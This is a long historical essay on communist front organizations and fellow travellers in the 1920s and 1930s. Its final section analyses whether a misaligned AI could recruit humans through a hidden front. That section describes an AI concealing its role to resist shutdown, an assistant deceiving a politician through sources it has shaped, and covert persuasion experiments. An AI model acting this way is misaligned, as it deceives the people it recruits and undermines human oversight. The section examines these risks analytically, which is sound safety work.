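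The chance to stand against Hitler probably drew more writers to the Soviet cause than the banquets did. More people visited the Soviet Union after 1933, when it looked to many like the only power ready to resist him. During the Spanish Civil War, Malraux refused to discredit the Soviet Union because it was arming the Republic.

### Gide: support, then a public break

Gide had heard Paz's speech in Paris and knew something about Soviet repression, but in January 1936 he still thought the alliance was worth the compromises it required. *Kampanjen mot Gide*, a Swedish account of the later campaign against him, reports that he refused that month to sign a protest about Soviet political prisoners. He said that it was easy to be noble in theory, and that the question was whether the Soviet Union felt strong enough to be tolerant.

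Ehrenburg and Malraux persuaded André Gide in May 1936 to make a long-planned visit to the Soviet Union. He chose his own companions, two of them party members, and spent the summer touring in great comfort. The comfort bothered him because so many of the people he saw were poor, and the uniformity of opinion bothered him too. At Gori, Stalin's birthplace, he tried to send Stalin a telegram of thanks, but his hosts would not let him address Stalin as "you" without adding a title such as "leader of the workers."

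VOKS and its partners received few guests more lavishly than André Gide in 1936. That November he published *Return from the USSR*, although friends on the left begged him to wait because of the war in Spain. He praised much of what he had seen but doubted that thought was less free in any other country, even Hitler's Germany.

### Rolland: private doubts

Rolland attacked Gide's book in the communist newspaper *L'Humanité* as mediocre and superficial, but his own papers are full of doubts. He had written to a friend that secret trials like Serge's were "untenable", and he repeatedly asked Soviet officials about a novel manuscript that police had taken from Serge. When he met Stalin in 1935, he asked about a new law allowing the death penalty for children as young as 12. In March 1937 he wrote to Stalin to plead for Nikolai Bukharin, the former head of the Comintern. Stalin did not reply,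 and Bukharin was shot a year later.

Rolland had reason to be careful, because his Russian wife's son lived in Moscow. He had also stated his priorities long before terror reached the scale of 1937. In 1933 he urged Gorky to get Serge a speedy trial "in the interest of the USSR", and he refused to join the committee working to bring Serge to France.

All this suggests that Rolland judged the alliance worth its drawbacks, but Soviet officials also deceived him. Yagoda told him several contradictory stories about Serge and the manuscript. Although Gorky's former wife, who knew the case well, was openly skeptical, Rolland noted in his diary how gently Yagoda spoke and wondered whether he might be a kind of lay saint.

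### Feuchtwanger: what he told his interpreter

Lion Feuchtwanger, a German Jewish novelist living in exile in France, arrived in Moscow in December 1936, within weeks of the publication of Gide's book. His hosts hoped he would answer it. His interpreter, D. Karavkina, wrote a report almost every day. Stern's *Moscow 1937* (2007) compares these reports with the book of the same title that Feuchtwanger published afterwards.

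| Subject | What he said in Moscow, according to Karavkina | What he wrote in *Moscow 1937* |
|---|---|---|
| Living standards | Resort staff earned 70 roubles a month and shoes cost 180 | Life was improving, and ordinary people could afford food and goods |
| Free speech | There was none, and "a bit more tolerance" was essential | Unlimited freedom would have meant freedom to vilify the state |
| Censorship | He was furious that *Pravda* wanted changes to his article, including a passage on the cult of Stalin | Soviet newspapers had not censored his articles |
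| The show trials | The trial of August 1936 had cost the Soviet Union two thirds of its supporters | The trials were justified |

Karavkina disliked him at first and may have made him sound more hostile than he was, but she had less reason to invent details such as the price of shoes. By her account, he gave way to *Pravda* on everything except a sentence about tolerance. If so, he knew that what he wrote about censorship was false.

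He had other warnings. The widow of Erich Mühsam, an anarchist poet whom the Nazis had murdered, came to his hotel room and told him the Soviet police had arrested her. He complained to Karavkina that Mühsam's widow was dragging him into her "ugly stories", but he agreed to see her again. An actress told him she had slept in a park for two weeks because she had nowhere to live. The book mentions neither woman and describes the whole city as contented.

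Feuchtwanger may have been sincere about the trials. Georgi Dimitrov spent an hour and a half trying to persuade him that the confessions of August 1936 were real, and failed. But on 8 January 1937 Feuchtwanger talked with Stalin for three hours, and later that month he attended the second big trial. He wrote that his doubts dissolved when he saw and heard the defendants. Stern thinks the meeting with Stalin is the most likely cause of the change. The Nazis had taken his house and his citizenship, which would also have made him reluctant to side with Stalin's enemies.

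Greed does not seem to explain Lion Feuchtwanger's support for the Soviet Union. When he negotiated a film of his novel *The Oppermanns*, he said he preferred to have it made in Moscow, although American companies had offered more money.

### The Webbs: trusting the documents

Sidney and Beatrice Webb had spent forty years studying British trade unions and local government, and were in their seventies when they toured the Soviet Union in 1932. Their book *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?* came out in 1935. They dropped the question mark from the next edition, in 1937, during the worst of the terror. They described Soviet institutions largely from constitutions, statutes and official reports, and on that basis denied that Stalin was a dictator. They also denied that there had been a general famine.

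Beatrice and Sidney Webb had access to evidence of the Soviet famine. Malcolm Muggeridge, who had married Beatrice's niece, reported it from the Soviet Union for the *Manchester Guardian* in March 1933, but Beatrice thought his articles hysterical. Nobody had asked her to keep quiet for the sake of an alliance. She and Sidney chose not to look at evidence that conflicted with Soviet documents, perhaps because the documents described the planned society they had always wanted.

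### Four explanations

David Caute's *The Fellow-Travellers* (1973) explains fellow travelers' sympathy for the Soviet Union as a late product of the Enlightenment. In Caute's view, they believed in reason, science and planning, and thought the Soviet Union was putting them into practice. They admired it from a distance and did not want a revolution at home. The Webbs fit this description very well. Feuchtwanger fits too, since he told Karavkina that however wonderful the Soviet Union was, he still preferred to live in Europe. But Bertrand Russell, who also believed firmly in reason and science, went to Russia in 1920 and described the trip as a "continually increasing nightmare". Caute's theory identifies the kind of people who were likely to be drawn to the Soviet Union, but it can't predict which of them would become fellow travelers.

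Paul Hollander's *Political Pilgrims* (1981) puts more weight on discontent. Hollander compared travel books about the Soviet Union with later ones about China and Cuba, and found that in all three cases intellectuals who felt estranged from their own societies went looking for a better one. Their hosts' "techniques of hospitality" then confirmed what they hoped to find. This pattern is good evidence that the appeal was not unique to Stalin's Russia. But estrangement is easy to find in almost any intellectual, so it does not by itself explain who became an admirer. Gide, for example, had quarreled with respectable France all his life, but he returned from the Soviet Union a critic.

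Stern adds the Soviet side of the story. Before the archives opened, nobody could show how carefully officials planned the visits or how they assessed the results. The German communist poet Johannes Becher, who helped found MORP, said bluntly that the task was to steer writers until they would "say what we want to hear", without letting them suspect that Moscow was giving directions. Front organizations used very similar concealment. But Becher was describing an intention, and Stern's evidence from Feuchtwanger's visit shows how much an observant guest could learn in spite of his hosts.

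Michael David-Fox used many of the same archives for *Showcasing the Great Experiment* (2012), but he treats the relationship as more of an exchange. Visitors wanted things from the Soviet Union, including influence over it, and became friends with the people who looked after them. They also learned that a "friend of the Soviet Union" had to praise it in public, whatever he said in private. His is the best account of Rolland, who politely lectured Stalin on French public opinion and thought he could do more good as an insider. It also explains why Feuchtwanger's public and private opinions differed. It explains less about the Webbs, who seem to have had few private doubts to hide.

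None of the four was simply Moscow's dupe. Gide, Rolland and Feuchtwanger all knew about political prisoners or censorship while they were still defending the Soviet Union. They knew much less about the scale of the killing, and they could not have known in 1936 that their ally against Hitler would sign a pact with him in 1939.

### Münzenberg's break with Moscow

Willi Münzenberg had recruited more fellow travelers than anyone, and he knew far more than they did about who was in charge. He was in Paris organizing aid for Spain in 1936 when the Comintern summoned him to Moscow. He arrived after the first show trial. The Comintern's disciplinary body, the International Control Commission, questioned him repeatedly about lax security in his committees and about a typist who was supposedly an agent of Franco. It let him off with a reprimand. Then the Comintern's leaders ordered him to stay and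 run their propaganda department. He persuaded them to let him finish his Spanish work first, and got his passport back only after the Italian communist Palmiro Togliatti intervened.

He never went back. Early in 1937 he had to hand over his Paris organizations to Bohumír Šmeral, the Czech communist who had worked with him at Amsterdam. For the next year or so he avoided an open quarrel. Gruber suggests that he still saw the Comintern as the most committed opponent of fascism and did not want to damage it. If so, his reasoning was now the same as Rolland's, though he was better informed.

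In 1938 Münzenberg started again without Comintern money, launching *Die Zukunft* (The Future), an anti-fascist weekly to which H. G. Wells, Thomas Mann and the British Labour leader Clement Attlee contributed. The German Communist Party announced his expulsion in the spring of 1939, accusing him of plotting with Trotskyists and refusing to submit his propaganda to party discipline. Gruber thinks some of the charges were accurate from the party's point of view, because Münzenberg had come to treat the fight against fascism as an end in itself.

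The 1939 pact ended his caution. He wrote that the Soviet Union had stabbed the working class in the back and that millions were now pointing east and shouting, "You, Stalin, are the traitor." He sided with Britain and France despite their conservative governments.

In May 1940, during the German invasion, the French interned him with other German refugees. In June his group marched south to escape the advancing army, and discipline broke down. He left his companions on 21 June to look for a car. That October his body turned up in a wood near Saint-Marcellin, in southeastern France, with a ligature around the neck. Gruber describes it as a wire garrote, others as a cord.

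Gruber rejects the idea that Münzenberg killed himself and considers the Gestapo and the Soviet secret police the likely suspects. He relies on an investigation by Kurt Kersten, a former employee of Münzenberg. Kersten found that the French authorities had destroyed the few surviving records in 1950, and without them it is hard to rule out suicide. Münzenberg was a wanted man in a defeated country, and Walter Benjamin killed himself in a similar position that September. Both police forces had a motive, and a Soviet agent had murdered Trotsky in Mexico in August. But nobody has produced a witness to Münzenberg's death, an order for it or a confession.

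## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The League against Imperialism makes a useful seventh case to set beside the six already described. Münzenberg and the Comintern founded it in Brussels in February 1927 to campaign for colonial independence, and many of its files survive in Moscow.

| Case | Cause | Who directed it | What they hid | What supporters could have known | Gains | Exposure | End |
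|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' Relief, 1921–35 | Famine relief, later strikes | Münzenberg, within the party line | Soviet subsidies; party control in Japan | That communists ran it | Food for some 200,000 people; a large press | Social Democrats' charges, then the Moscow archives | Nazis wrecked the German section; Moscow closed the rest |
| League against Imperialism, 1927–37 | Colonial independence | Münzenberg's Berlin office, then increasingly Moscow | Moscow's say over budget, staff and manifestos | Its Comintern ties, from October 1927 | Contacts and training for future national leaders | Socialist inquiry, 1927 | Purge after 1929; move to London, 1933; dissolution there, 1937 |
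| Peace committees, from 1932 | Peace, opposition to fascism | Communist fractions; later a Soviet-funded council | Majorities arranged beforehand; sources of money | That communists were prominent | Mass meetings and signatures, but no clear change of policy | Former members; Congress; the World Peace Council itself | American League dissolved after the 1939 pact; the Council survives |
| Brown Book and London inquiry, 1933 | Defense of the Reichstag fire defendants | Münzenberg and Katz | Guesswork in the book; selection of witnesses | Little, unless they asked | Worldwide publicity; perhaps some influence on the court | Koestler's memoirs; Tobias's research | The trial finished |
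| Popular Front, 1934–39 | Alliance against fascism | Party leaders, with Stalin's permission | Comintern advisers and instructions | Who the communists were and what they ultimately wanted | Election victories; reforms in France | Little to expose | Radicals left in 1938; Franco won in 1939 |
| American Student Union, 1935–41 | Peace, then collective security | Young Communist League | Some leaders' party ties; fraction meetings | That communists helped lead it | Very large demonstrations | The vote on Finland | Liberals left; collapse in 1941 |
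| Writers, 1935–39 | Defense of culture against fascism | Ehrenburg and Soviet cultural officials | Stalin's approval; staged visits | Political prisoners and censorship | Famous names; favorable books | Gide's book; the archives | Separate breaks with Moscow |

In *We Are Neither Visionaries Nor Utopian Dreamers*, Petersson found that the Indian communist M. N. Roy proposed the League as a permanent organization, and that Münzenberg, whom historians used to credit with the idea, mainly wanted a congress. Roy wanted the League to be "a neutral intermediary" between the Comintern and nationalist movements in the colonies. Its members included Jawaharlal Nehru, later prime minister of India, and Mohammad Hatta, later a leader of independent Indonesia, along with European socialists and pacifists.

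The League told the public it belonged to no party, but Petersson divides the people in its Berlin office into a core of trusted communists and the "believers", mostly nationalists and socialists, whom the core never treated as equals. One of the staff, Hansin Liau, came to describe himself as an "oppressed colonial slave" of the League.

### What supporters knew

In at least two of these cases, supporters knew that communists were involved, although people often assume that most supporters of a front had no idea who directed it. The Popular Front is the clearest exception, since Blum signed a pact with a party that he believed was following Moscow's instructions. But the Popular Front was an open alliance, so the American Student Union is stronger evidence against the assumption. It had a hidden core, yet anyone active in it knew that communists helped to lead it.

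Members usually could not see where the communists settled their position. The students did not attend the fraction's meetings. Rolland knew that Münzenberg had taken over the Amsterdam committee, but perhaps not that the organizers had counted the votes in advance.

The assumption that most supporters were unwitting is probably right about the people with the weakest ties, such as readers of the Brown Book, signers of the Stockholm Appeal and members of affiliated unions. They far outnumbered the active members, so whether the assumption holds overall depends largely on whether one counts people like a garment worker whose union joined on her behalf. Nobody surveyed any of these groups at the time.

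### Famous names and hidden votes

Organizers used famous names to attract strangers, and majorities arranged in advance to control what happened once they came. The names seem to have mattered more in most cases. The London inquiry depended on eight respectable lawyers, and the writers' congress had little to offer except its speakers.

The League against Imperialism is the clearest case of communists keeping control of a front while losing its prominent allies. The Comintern had insisted in 1926 that the organization must "remain in our hands", and it did. But communist delegates turned on their allies at the League's second congress, in Frankfurt in July 1929. In the purge that followed, the League lost Nehru, Hatta, the British socialist James Maxton and the Dutch trade unionist Edo Fimmen. By 1931 Comintern officials had admitted mistakes, but Petersson thinks that by then it was too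 late to rebuild the alliance.

The American Student Union fits this generalization worst. President Roosevelt had sent it a friendly greeting, but a finished resolution and a disciplined bloc mattered more when the delegates at Madison voted on Finland. They rejected the amendment even though Lash, their best-known leader, supported it.

### Sound causes and a restrained core

The League was at its most popular just after the Brussels congress, when Moscow gave it hardly any direction. The case for colonial independence was also strong, so the League's first months support the view that a front works best when its cause is sound and the core leaves it alone. Petersson, however, thinks the neglect did harm. The League lived on Moscow's money and so needed Moscow's attention, but officials there put off decisions about funding and instructions until June 1927, by which time enthusiasm had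 begun to fade. Meanwhile, Münzenberg was trying to get Piatnitsky to repay the cost of the congress.

The Brown Book fits the pattern least well. The four communist defendants were innocent and the Nazi terror was real, but Münzenberg and Katz did not rely on those facts alone. They chose the witnesses, filled gaps with guesswork and smeared van der Lubbe. Their campaign was still perhaps the greatest publicity success of the seven cases.

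Seven famous cases are also a poor guide to what made a front succeed, because the failures left fewer traces. The Nation's *Willi the Red*, a scathing review of McMeekin's biography, says that many of Münzenberg's organizations and publications "never had a life outside his office". Some of these failures may have had excellent causes and very restrained leaders.

### Changes of line and exposure

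The effects of exposure and of a change of line are easier to separate in the case of the League against Imperialism, because the two happened at different times. Friedrich Adler, who led the socialist parties' international, ordered an investigation of the League, which concluded in October 1927 that it had close ties to the Comintern. The international then barred its member parties from joining. The League lost many potential allies, but Nehru and the other prominent members stayed until communists began applying the line of "class against class" inside it. Bohumír Šmeral, whom the Comintern had sent to work at the Berlin office, told his superiors in 1930 that the League's misfortune was to have been founded under the united front.

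The 1939 pact did similar damage to the American League and the Student Union. A change of line did more harm than exposure, probably because it required members to act against their own opinions, whereas they already knew what was exposed or had heard it from the organization's enemies. Lash worked beside communists for years, but he would not agree that Britain could do without American aid.

Workers' Relief fits the pattern least well. It was still drawing crowds in Berlin in 1931, three years into the Comintern's "class against class" line, and it lost its strongest section to the Nazis. But a change of line may still have ended it, if Riddell is right that the Comintern's search for allies in Britain and France made the organization's colonial campaigns awkward. The World Peace Council is another exception, since it has survived both the expulsion of the Yugoslavs and its own statement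 about Soviet money.

### What has become of Koch's claims

These comparisons assume that somebody in Moscow could direct a front, but historians disagree about how far this was possible. Stephen Koch, an American novelist, gave the most sweeping account in *Double Lives* (1994). He described Münzenberg as both a spymaster and a propagandist, and said Soviet agents had seduced the writers around him. Times Higher Education's *Stalin's little helper* praised the book as a "substantial and well-documented" contribution, though the reviewer disliked its style. Washington Examiner's *Useful Idiots* (2004) credited Münzenberg with inventing the Popular Front.

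Several of Koch's claims have not held up. He wrote that Münzenberg was behind the publicity for Sacco and Vanzetti, but according to Scammell in The New York Review of Books, Koch withdrew this claim in a revised edition ten years later and softened the charge of espionage. Petersson found that Koch had called the League against Imperialism an instrument of "sabotage and espionage" without examining the matter further.

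Koch did not withdraw his claim that Stalin and Hitler had secretly worked together over the Reichstag fire trial, but in a 2006 letter to The New York Review of Books he said he had clearly labeled it as speculation. He had no document to prove it. The claim is hard to reconcile with Hitler's fury at the verdict, and ordinary diplomacy is enough to explain the Bulgarians' release.

Dimitrov, Thorez and Stalin, not Münzenberg, made the 1934 decisions behind the Popular Front. Even among the German exiles in Paris, Social Democrats were the first to propose a Popular Front committee. In his letter, Koch argued that his view of the Comintern's motives was close to the accepted one. That is fair for the period after late 1934, when Soviet foreign policy and the new line clearly matched, but it does not make Münzenberg the author of the policy.

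### Who decided

Sean McMeekin's case for Moscow's control has a much firmer basis. He found nearly the whole record of Münzenberg's dealings with the Comintern, including the requests for money. Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes, who have published several volumes of documents from the same archives, reach a similar conclusion about the American party. The best evidence of that control is the Comintern's instruction of September 1939 to treat the war as imperialist on both sides. Some parties' leaders had already publicly supported the war against Hitler when they received it, so they cannot have come to the new policy by themselves.

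Petersson, Braskén and the British historian Andrew Thorpe put more weight on local initiative. Yet Petersson has also supplied some of the best evidence for Moscow's control. In an interview by Nadi (2017), *Willi Münzenberg, the League Against imperialism, and the Comintern*, he said that Moscow made every important decision about the League's budget and staff, and about the writing of its resolutions and pamphlets. He added that the Comintern feared the League might become an independent anti-imperialist "International". Münzenberg could not resign freely, and had to ask to leave the League in June 1933 and again in August before a commission in Moscow released him.

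McMeekin's documents contain good evidence that Münzenberg took the initiative. Scammell points out that they show him starting his first anti-fascist movement and his program to feed German workers before the Comintern approved them. Braskén's book adds a letter of February 1924, which the Italian blog post *La disputa tra KPD Comintern e PCRB a proposito del Soccorso rosso* (2021) quotes. In the letter, Münzenberg told the German party's provisional chairman, Walter Stöcker, that he belonged to a different faction, and he questioned the party's whole approach to propaganda and organization. The letter is strong evidence that he was independent of the German leaders, but it does not establish that he could defy Moscow.

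Thorpe studied the British party rather than its fronts. He concluded from the Moscow files that the party was "to a large extent, the master of its own fate". He notes, among other examples, that it failed to give £50 to the Comintern's press bulletin, refused for some time to start a daily paper, and made no real effort in 1928 to set up a breakaway seamen's union.

The labor historians McIlroy and Campbell answer that Thorpe gives small refusals the same weight as large ones. They note that the British party's newspaper first criticized a Soviet action in an editorial in 1956, when it called the Soviet athletics team's withdrawal from a London meeting "regrettable". The team had withdrawn because police had arrested one of its discus throwers for stealing hats. McIlroy and Campbell find no case between 1920 and 1930 in which the party opposed the Comintern on strategy. In March 1928 the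 party's Central Committee withdrew its own policy statement and unanimously adopted Moscow's, although J. R. Campbell, a party leader, had objected that the demand for a turn to the left "does not come from the Party itself".

McIlroy and Campbell also report that Moscow sent at least £60,000 in 1921–22, when members' subscriptions provided less than 3 percent of the party's income. By Thorpe's own calculation, the subsidy for 1927 equaled two thirds of the income of the entire Labour Party. McIlroy and Campbell think British communists followed the Comintern mainly because they regarded it as their own leadership, not because the money bought their obedience, though it did keep the party alive and make it easier for full-time staff to stay loyal.

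On major policy, McIlroy and Campbell have the stronger argument. Some members welcomed the new line of 1928, but that does not mean the policy came from them. Mary McCarthy, a young cotton worker, said that it suited "our mood of frustration and despair". The implications for the fronts are less clear, because a communist accepted the Comintern's authority on joining the party, whereas a pacifist who joined a peace committee had agreed only to oppose war.

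### Who knew

The archives are much weaker evidence of what supporters knew, because officials mostly recorded their own intentions and spending. Scammell writes that dozens of people signed Münzenberg's petitions with no idea who he was. The Nation objects to McMeekin's picture of intellectuals under a spell, and says that Einstein, Barbusse and Brecht needed no help from Münzenberg to oppose the Nazis. Both points can be true, since a person can know exactly what he is signing without knowing who arranged it.

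Supporters' purposes are easier to see in the practical work. Braskén's *Creating Spaces of International Solidarity* (2013) lists the Workers' Relief campaigns for hungry Germans in 1923–24 and for British miners in 1926. A miner's family had an obvious reason to accept food, whatever the Comintern hoped to gain. This supports Braskén's view of the supporters without contradicting McMeekin's view of the leaders.

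Reginald Bridgeman, the British socialist who took over the League against Imperialism in 1933, is harder to classify. Communists outnumbered him in its London secretariat. A British intelligence report quoted one of them, Percy Glading, as saying that Münzenberg had tried to get rid of Bridgeman because he refused to become a communist. Yet in 1967 Bridgeman still insisted that the League "was not a Communist front organisation". He may have been protecting old friends or describing what he saw. When he took charge, the former leadership sent him only an out-of-date list of addresses, and he had to rebuild the League's work from the beginning.

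### Whether it mattered

The historians also measure success differently. Petersson thinks the League failed as the Comintern's channel to the colonies, but credits it with teaching future leaders to plan campaigns, draw up budgets and hold public meetings. Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, recalled the Brussels congress with gratitude when he opened the Bandung conference of Asian and African states in 1955. The members' purposes therefore outlasted the Comintern's, though Nehru and Hatta would surely have found other ways to learn politics.

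Thorpe argues that the 1928 line did the British party less harm than most historians think. McIlroy and Campbell reply that the party had 7,377 members in August 1927 and, apart from two unusual months, did not exceed that number until July 1935. They concede that nobody can know how the party would have grown under a different policy. Every estimate of what a front would have achieved without Moscow has the same problem, because the front might have been freer but also much poorer.

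Estimates of a front's influence are also unreliable because both sides had reasons to inflate them. The front's leaders wanted to impress donors and their superiors in Moscow, while the police and congressional investigators wanted to show how serious the threat was. In July 1932 the Comintern's bureau in Berlin told the League's representatives not to admit that activity there had declined, and to say instead that they were concentrating on literature in the languages of the colonies. German security officials meanwhile described an international network of the League's "men of confidence". Petersson considers this an exaggeration, since the network consisted of fairly few people. Historians therefore should not trust a figure for a front more because both sides accept it, though they normally would with other subjects.

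## Could a misaligned AI recruit people in the same way?

The fronts got useful work from many thousands of people who did not know who settled the policy. Some writers on AI safety fear that a misaligned AI, a system pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend, could get human help by similar means. The argument has four steps:

1. The AI needs things done that it cannot do by itself, such as guarding a building or voting against a law that would shut it down.
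2. Many people would refuse if they knew whom they were serving.
3. People who believe in a cause will work for it cheaply, and most of them do not investigate who wrote the agenda.
4. An AI that built an organization around a popular cause and hid its own part in it would therefore have willing helpers.

The second step depends on the job. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) hire people for errands. The company said more than 776,000 people had signed up by the time JURIST published *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). They presumably do not mind taking orders from software, but agreeing to help an AI escape its developers' control is very different.

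An AI with money would find it simpler to hire someone for an errand than to set up a front organization. It would need a front for things that are hard to buy. A legislator will discount a thousand letters if she learns that somebody paid for them, and a paid employee has less reason than a believer to stay when the work becomes unpopular.

### Two essays on persuasion

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, argues that a short conversation is unlikely to change anyone's important beliefs. People evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so few easy tricks should still work. The essay considers prolonged contact a greater risk, because friends and spouses influence people over hundreds of hours, and an AI companion or assistant could spend that much time with everybody at once.

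The essay gives rough probabilities that its author called "very made-up". It puts a 30 percent chance on an AI companion as influential as a charismatic, opinionated partner being possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. The author estimated that the danger from persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from ordinary alignment failure.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a more recent essay, argues that most people imagine the wrong situation, with the AI as a salesman. The essay describes a busy politician whose AI assistant has been right many times. The assistant now falsely warns that a longtime adviser is disloyal. A think tank report, a remark from the chief of staff and many emails from constituents seem to confirm the warning, but the same AI has shaped all of them. When the politician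 asks for the other side, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments.

This scenario assumes that nobody takes precautions and that different AI systems may cooperate in the lie. In the scenario, a rival system might expose the lie but would probably not be in a position to do so. The politician's assistant is not a front, because everyone can see that it is an AI and nobody has to join anything. The false agreement among its sources is closer to the historical cases, such as the French alliance of 1935, in which communists appeared under three different names.

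### Persuasion in the open and by stealth

Researchers have since measured some of what the essayists had to guess. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday purposes. After four ordinary weeks, the researchers secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue, when relevant, against each user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). The other participants kept an unmodified chatbot for the next eight weeks. Some of them then had one conversation with a bot that openly argued against their view.

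In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and signed with a name and email address.

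In the table, a standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Study | What people experienced | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of occasional hidden arguments | 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote |
| Velez and colleagues | One open argument | 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, first experiment | One conversation about a petition | 12.8 points more people signed |
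| Hackenburg and colleagues, second experiment | The same, with different persuasive strategies | 19.7 points more people signed |

The hidden arguments had little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations. Four in ten of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give it more openings. The mentions were also weak, since people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations, but their opinions changed no more than other people's.

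The users were also slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could not easily steer its users in secret. They point out that their instructions were deliberately restrained, and that a company could also train a model specifically to persuade.

But their result is less reassuring about fronts than about chatbots, because front organizations never hid that they wanted to persuade people. The Stockholm Appeal openly asked for signatures, though its organizers hid who paid for the campaign. The single open argument is therefore the better comparison for fronts, and it moved opinion about ten times as far.

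The petition study fits the historical pattern even better. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but they increased signing mostly among people who already did. Fronts also worked mainly by getting sympathizers to act. Signers agreed to receive email from the sponsoring organization, so each new signature gave it an address for its next campaign.

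Both studies paid people to talk to the AI, so they did not test the hardest part of recruitment, which is getting people to start a conversation. By Hackenburg and colleagues' figures, an organizer would need about 5,000 to 8,000 conversations to gain 1,000 extra signatures. An AI could hold them all in an afternoon if it could find that many strangers willing to chat about a petition for seven minutes. Fronts in the 1930s solved this problem with famous speakers and affiliated unions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that larger models and special training make a conversation more persuasive. Those improvements do not get more people to start talking to an AI.

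### Strangers on Reddit

Over about four months, researchers from the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They did this without telling anyone. According to The Decoder, the comments received 137 "deltas", which users award to commenters who have changed or seriously challenged their view. That is about one delta for every 13 comments.

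In a secret experiment on Reddit, accounts posting AI-generated comments invented personal histories to suit their arguments. They posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Many of the forum's members were furious when moderators told them about the experiment in April 2025. The university had formally warned the lead researcher but at first refused to block publication. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

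The experiment is good evidence that people will mistake an AI for a human in a written argument and will sometimes say it changed their minds, but it is weaker evidence of lasting persuasion. Users of this forum have asked for opposing arguments, awarding a delta takes almost no effort, and nobody checked what they believed a month later. The researchers also didn't ask users to do anything beyond arguing, whereas a front would want them to come to the next meeting.

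### Filling the posts in a front

A front also needs a cause, sponsors, a secretary, local helpers and money. The cause is the easiest to supply, since an AI can adopt one that people already care about. OpenAI has described a campaign it named "Data Center Bandwagon", in which operators from China tested messages opposing data center construction in the United States. The campaign does not seem to have changed public opinion.

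Real sponsors are harder to get than fake ones. The International Burke Institute, which presents itself as an Israel-based community of experts, listed at least three people from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of it, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned a group of Russian accounts that had promoted the institute. The Münzenberg network had used Einstein's name in much the same way, and he protested to the newspapers. A famous person who has agreed to help is much more useful, because reporters can call to confirm the endorsement.

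The secretary's work consists largely of letters, lists and agendas, which AI models do well. Managing people is harder for them. Andon Labs, an AI startup, put a version of Anthropic's Claude in charge of the staff at a shop in San Francisco, where it dismissed an employee. Perrigo (2026) first reported the dismissal in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Claude was slow to act because the staff handbook had dropped out of its working memory, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026). A communist fraction would soon have replaced a secretary who forgot its rules, but AI memory has been improving, and further improvement may well remove this weakness.

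The best data on local helpers come from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), which examined all 303 public listings on RentAHuman on one day in February 2026. Software had posted 99 of them, though a person may have been behind the software in any given case. The site labeled all 99 posters "human", so applicants could not tell who was hiring. They saw a description of the task but not its purpose, much like a German worker when a communist handed him a petition about overtime.

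Those 303 listings drew nearly 51,000 applications, but few of the jobs seem to have been done. Only 37 listings were marked complete, and 35 of these had no record of anyone filling the job. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported that the site has since grown to more than 11,000 advertisements. One agent that was helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and, without being told, paid a person to bring more. This shows only modest initiative, but local organizers spend much of their time on jobs like this.

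According to JURIST, an agent on the site usually works for a company or a developer, who presumably supplies the money. There is little evidence that an AI could raise its own. In an experiment by the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry, an agent called Cass tried to save itself by selling mugs, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026). Fry had staged the situation, so Cass's behavior is poor evidence of what agents do unprompted. The conversations in the first petition experiment also raised little money, increasing donations to the sponsoring organization by only eight pence per person.

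### The Social Research Center

The closest modern parallel to a communist front was run by people using ChatGPT. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about Russian and Iranian groups whose ChatGPT accounts it had banned. The Russian group ran a body called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The group mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and it also seems to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

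Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) gives the fullest account of the staff. The center recruited people in Latin America to do research, apparently without mentioning Russia. The recruits worked "in good faith", according to OpenAI, and wrote much of what the center published. The operators seem to have controlled them through an invented person named "Mia Clark", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported.

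This was a front by the definition used for the communist cases, because it had a respectable public purpose, a hidden core and unwitting supporters, some of them on its staff. It was also more secretive than most communist fronts, since its researchers apparently did not know that any Russians were involved.

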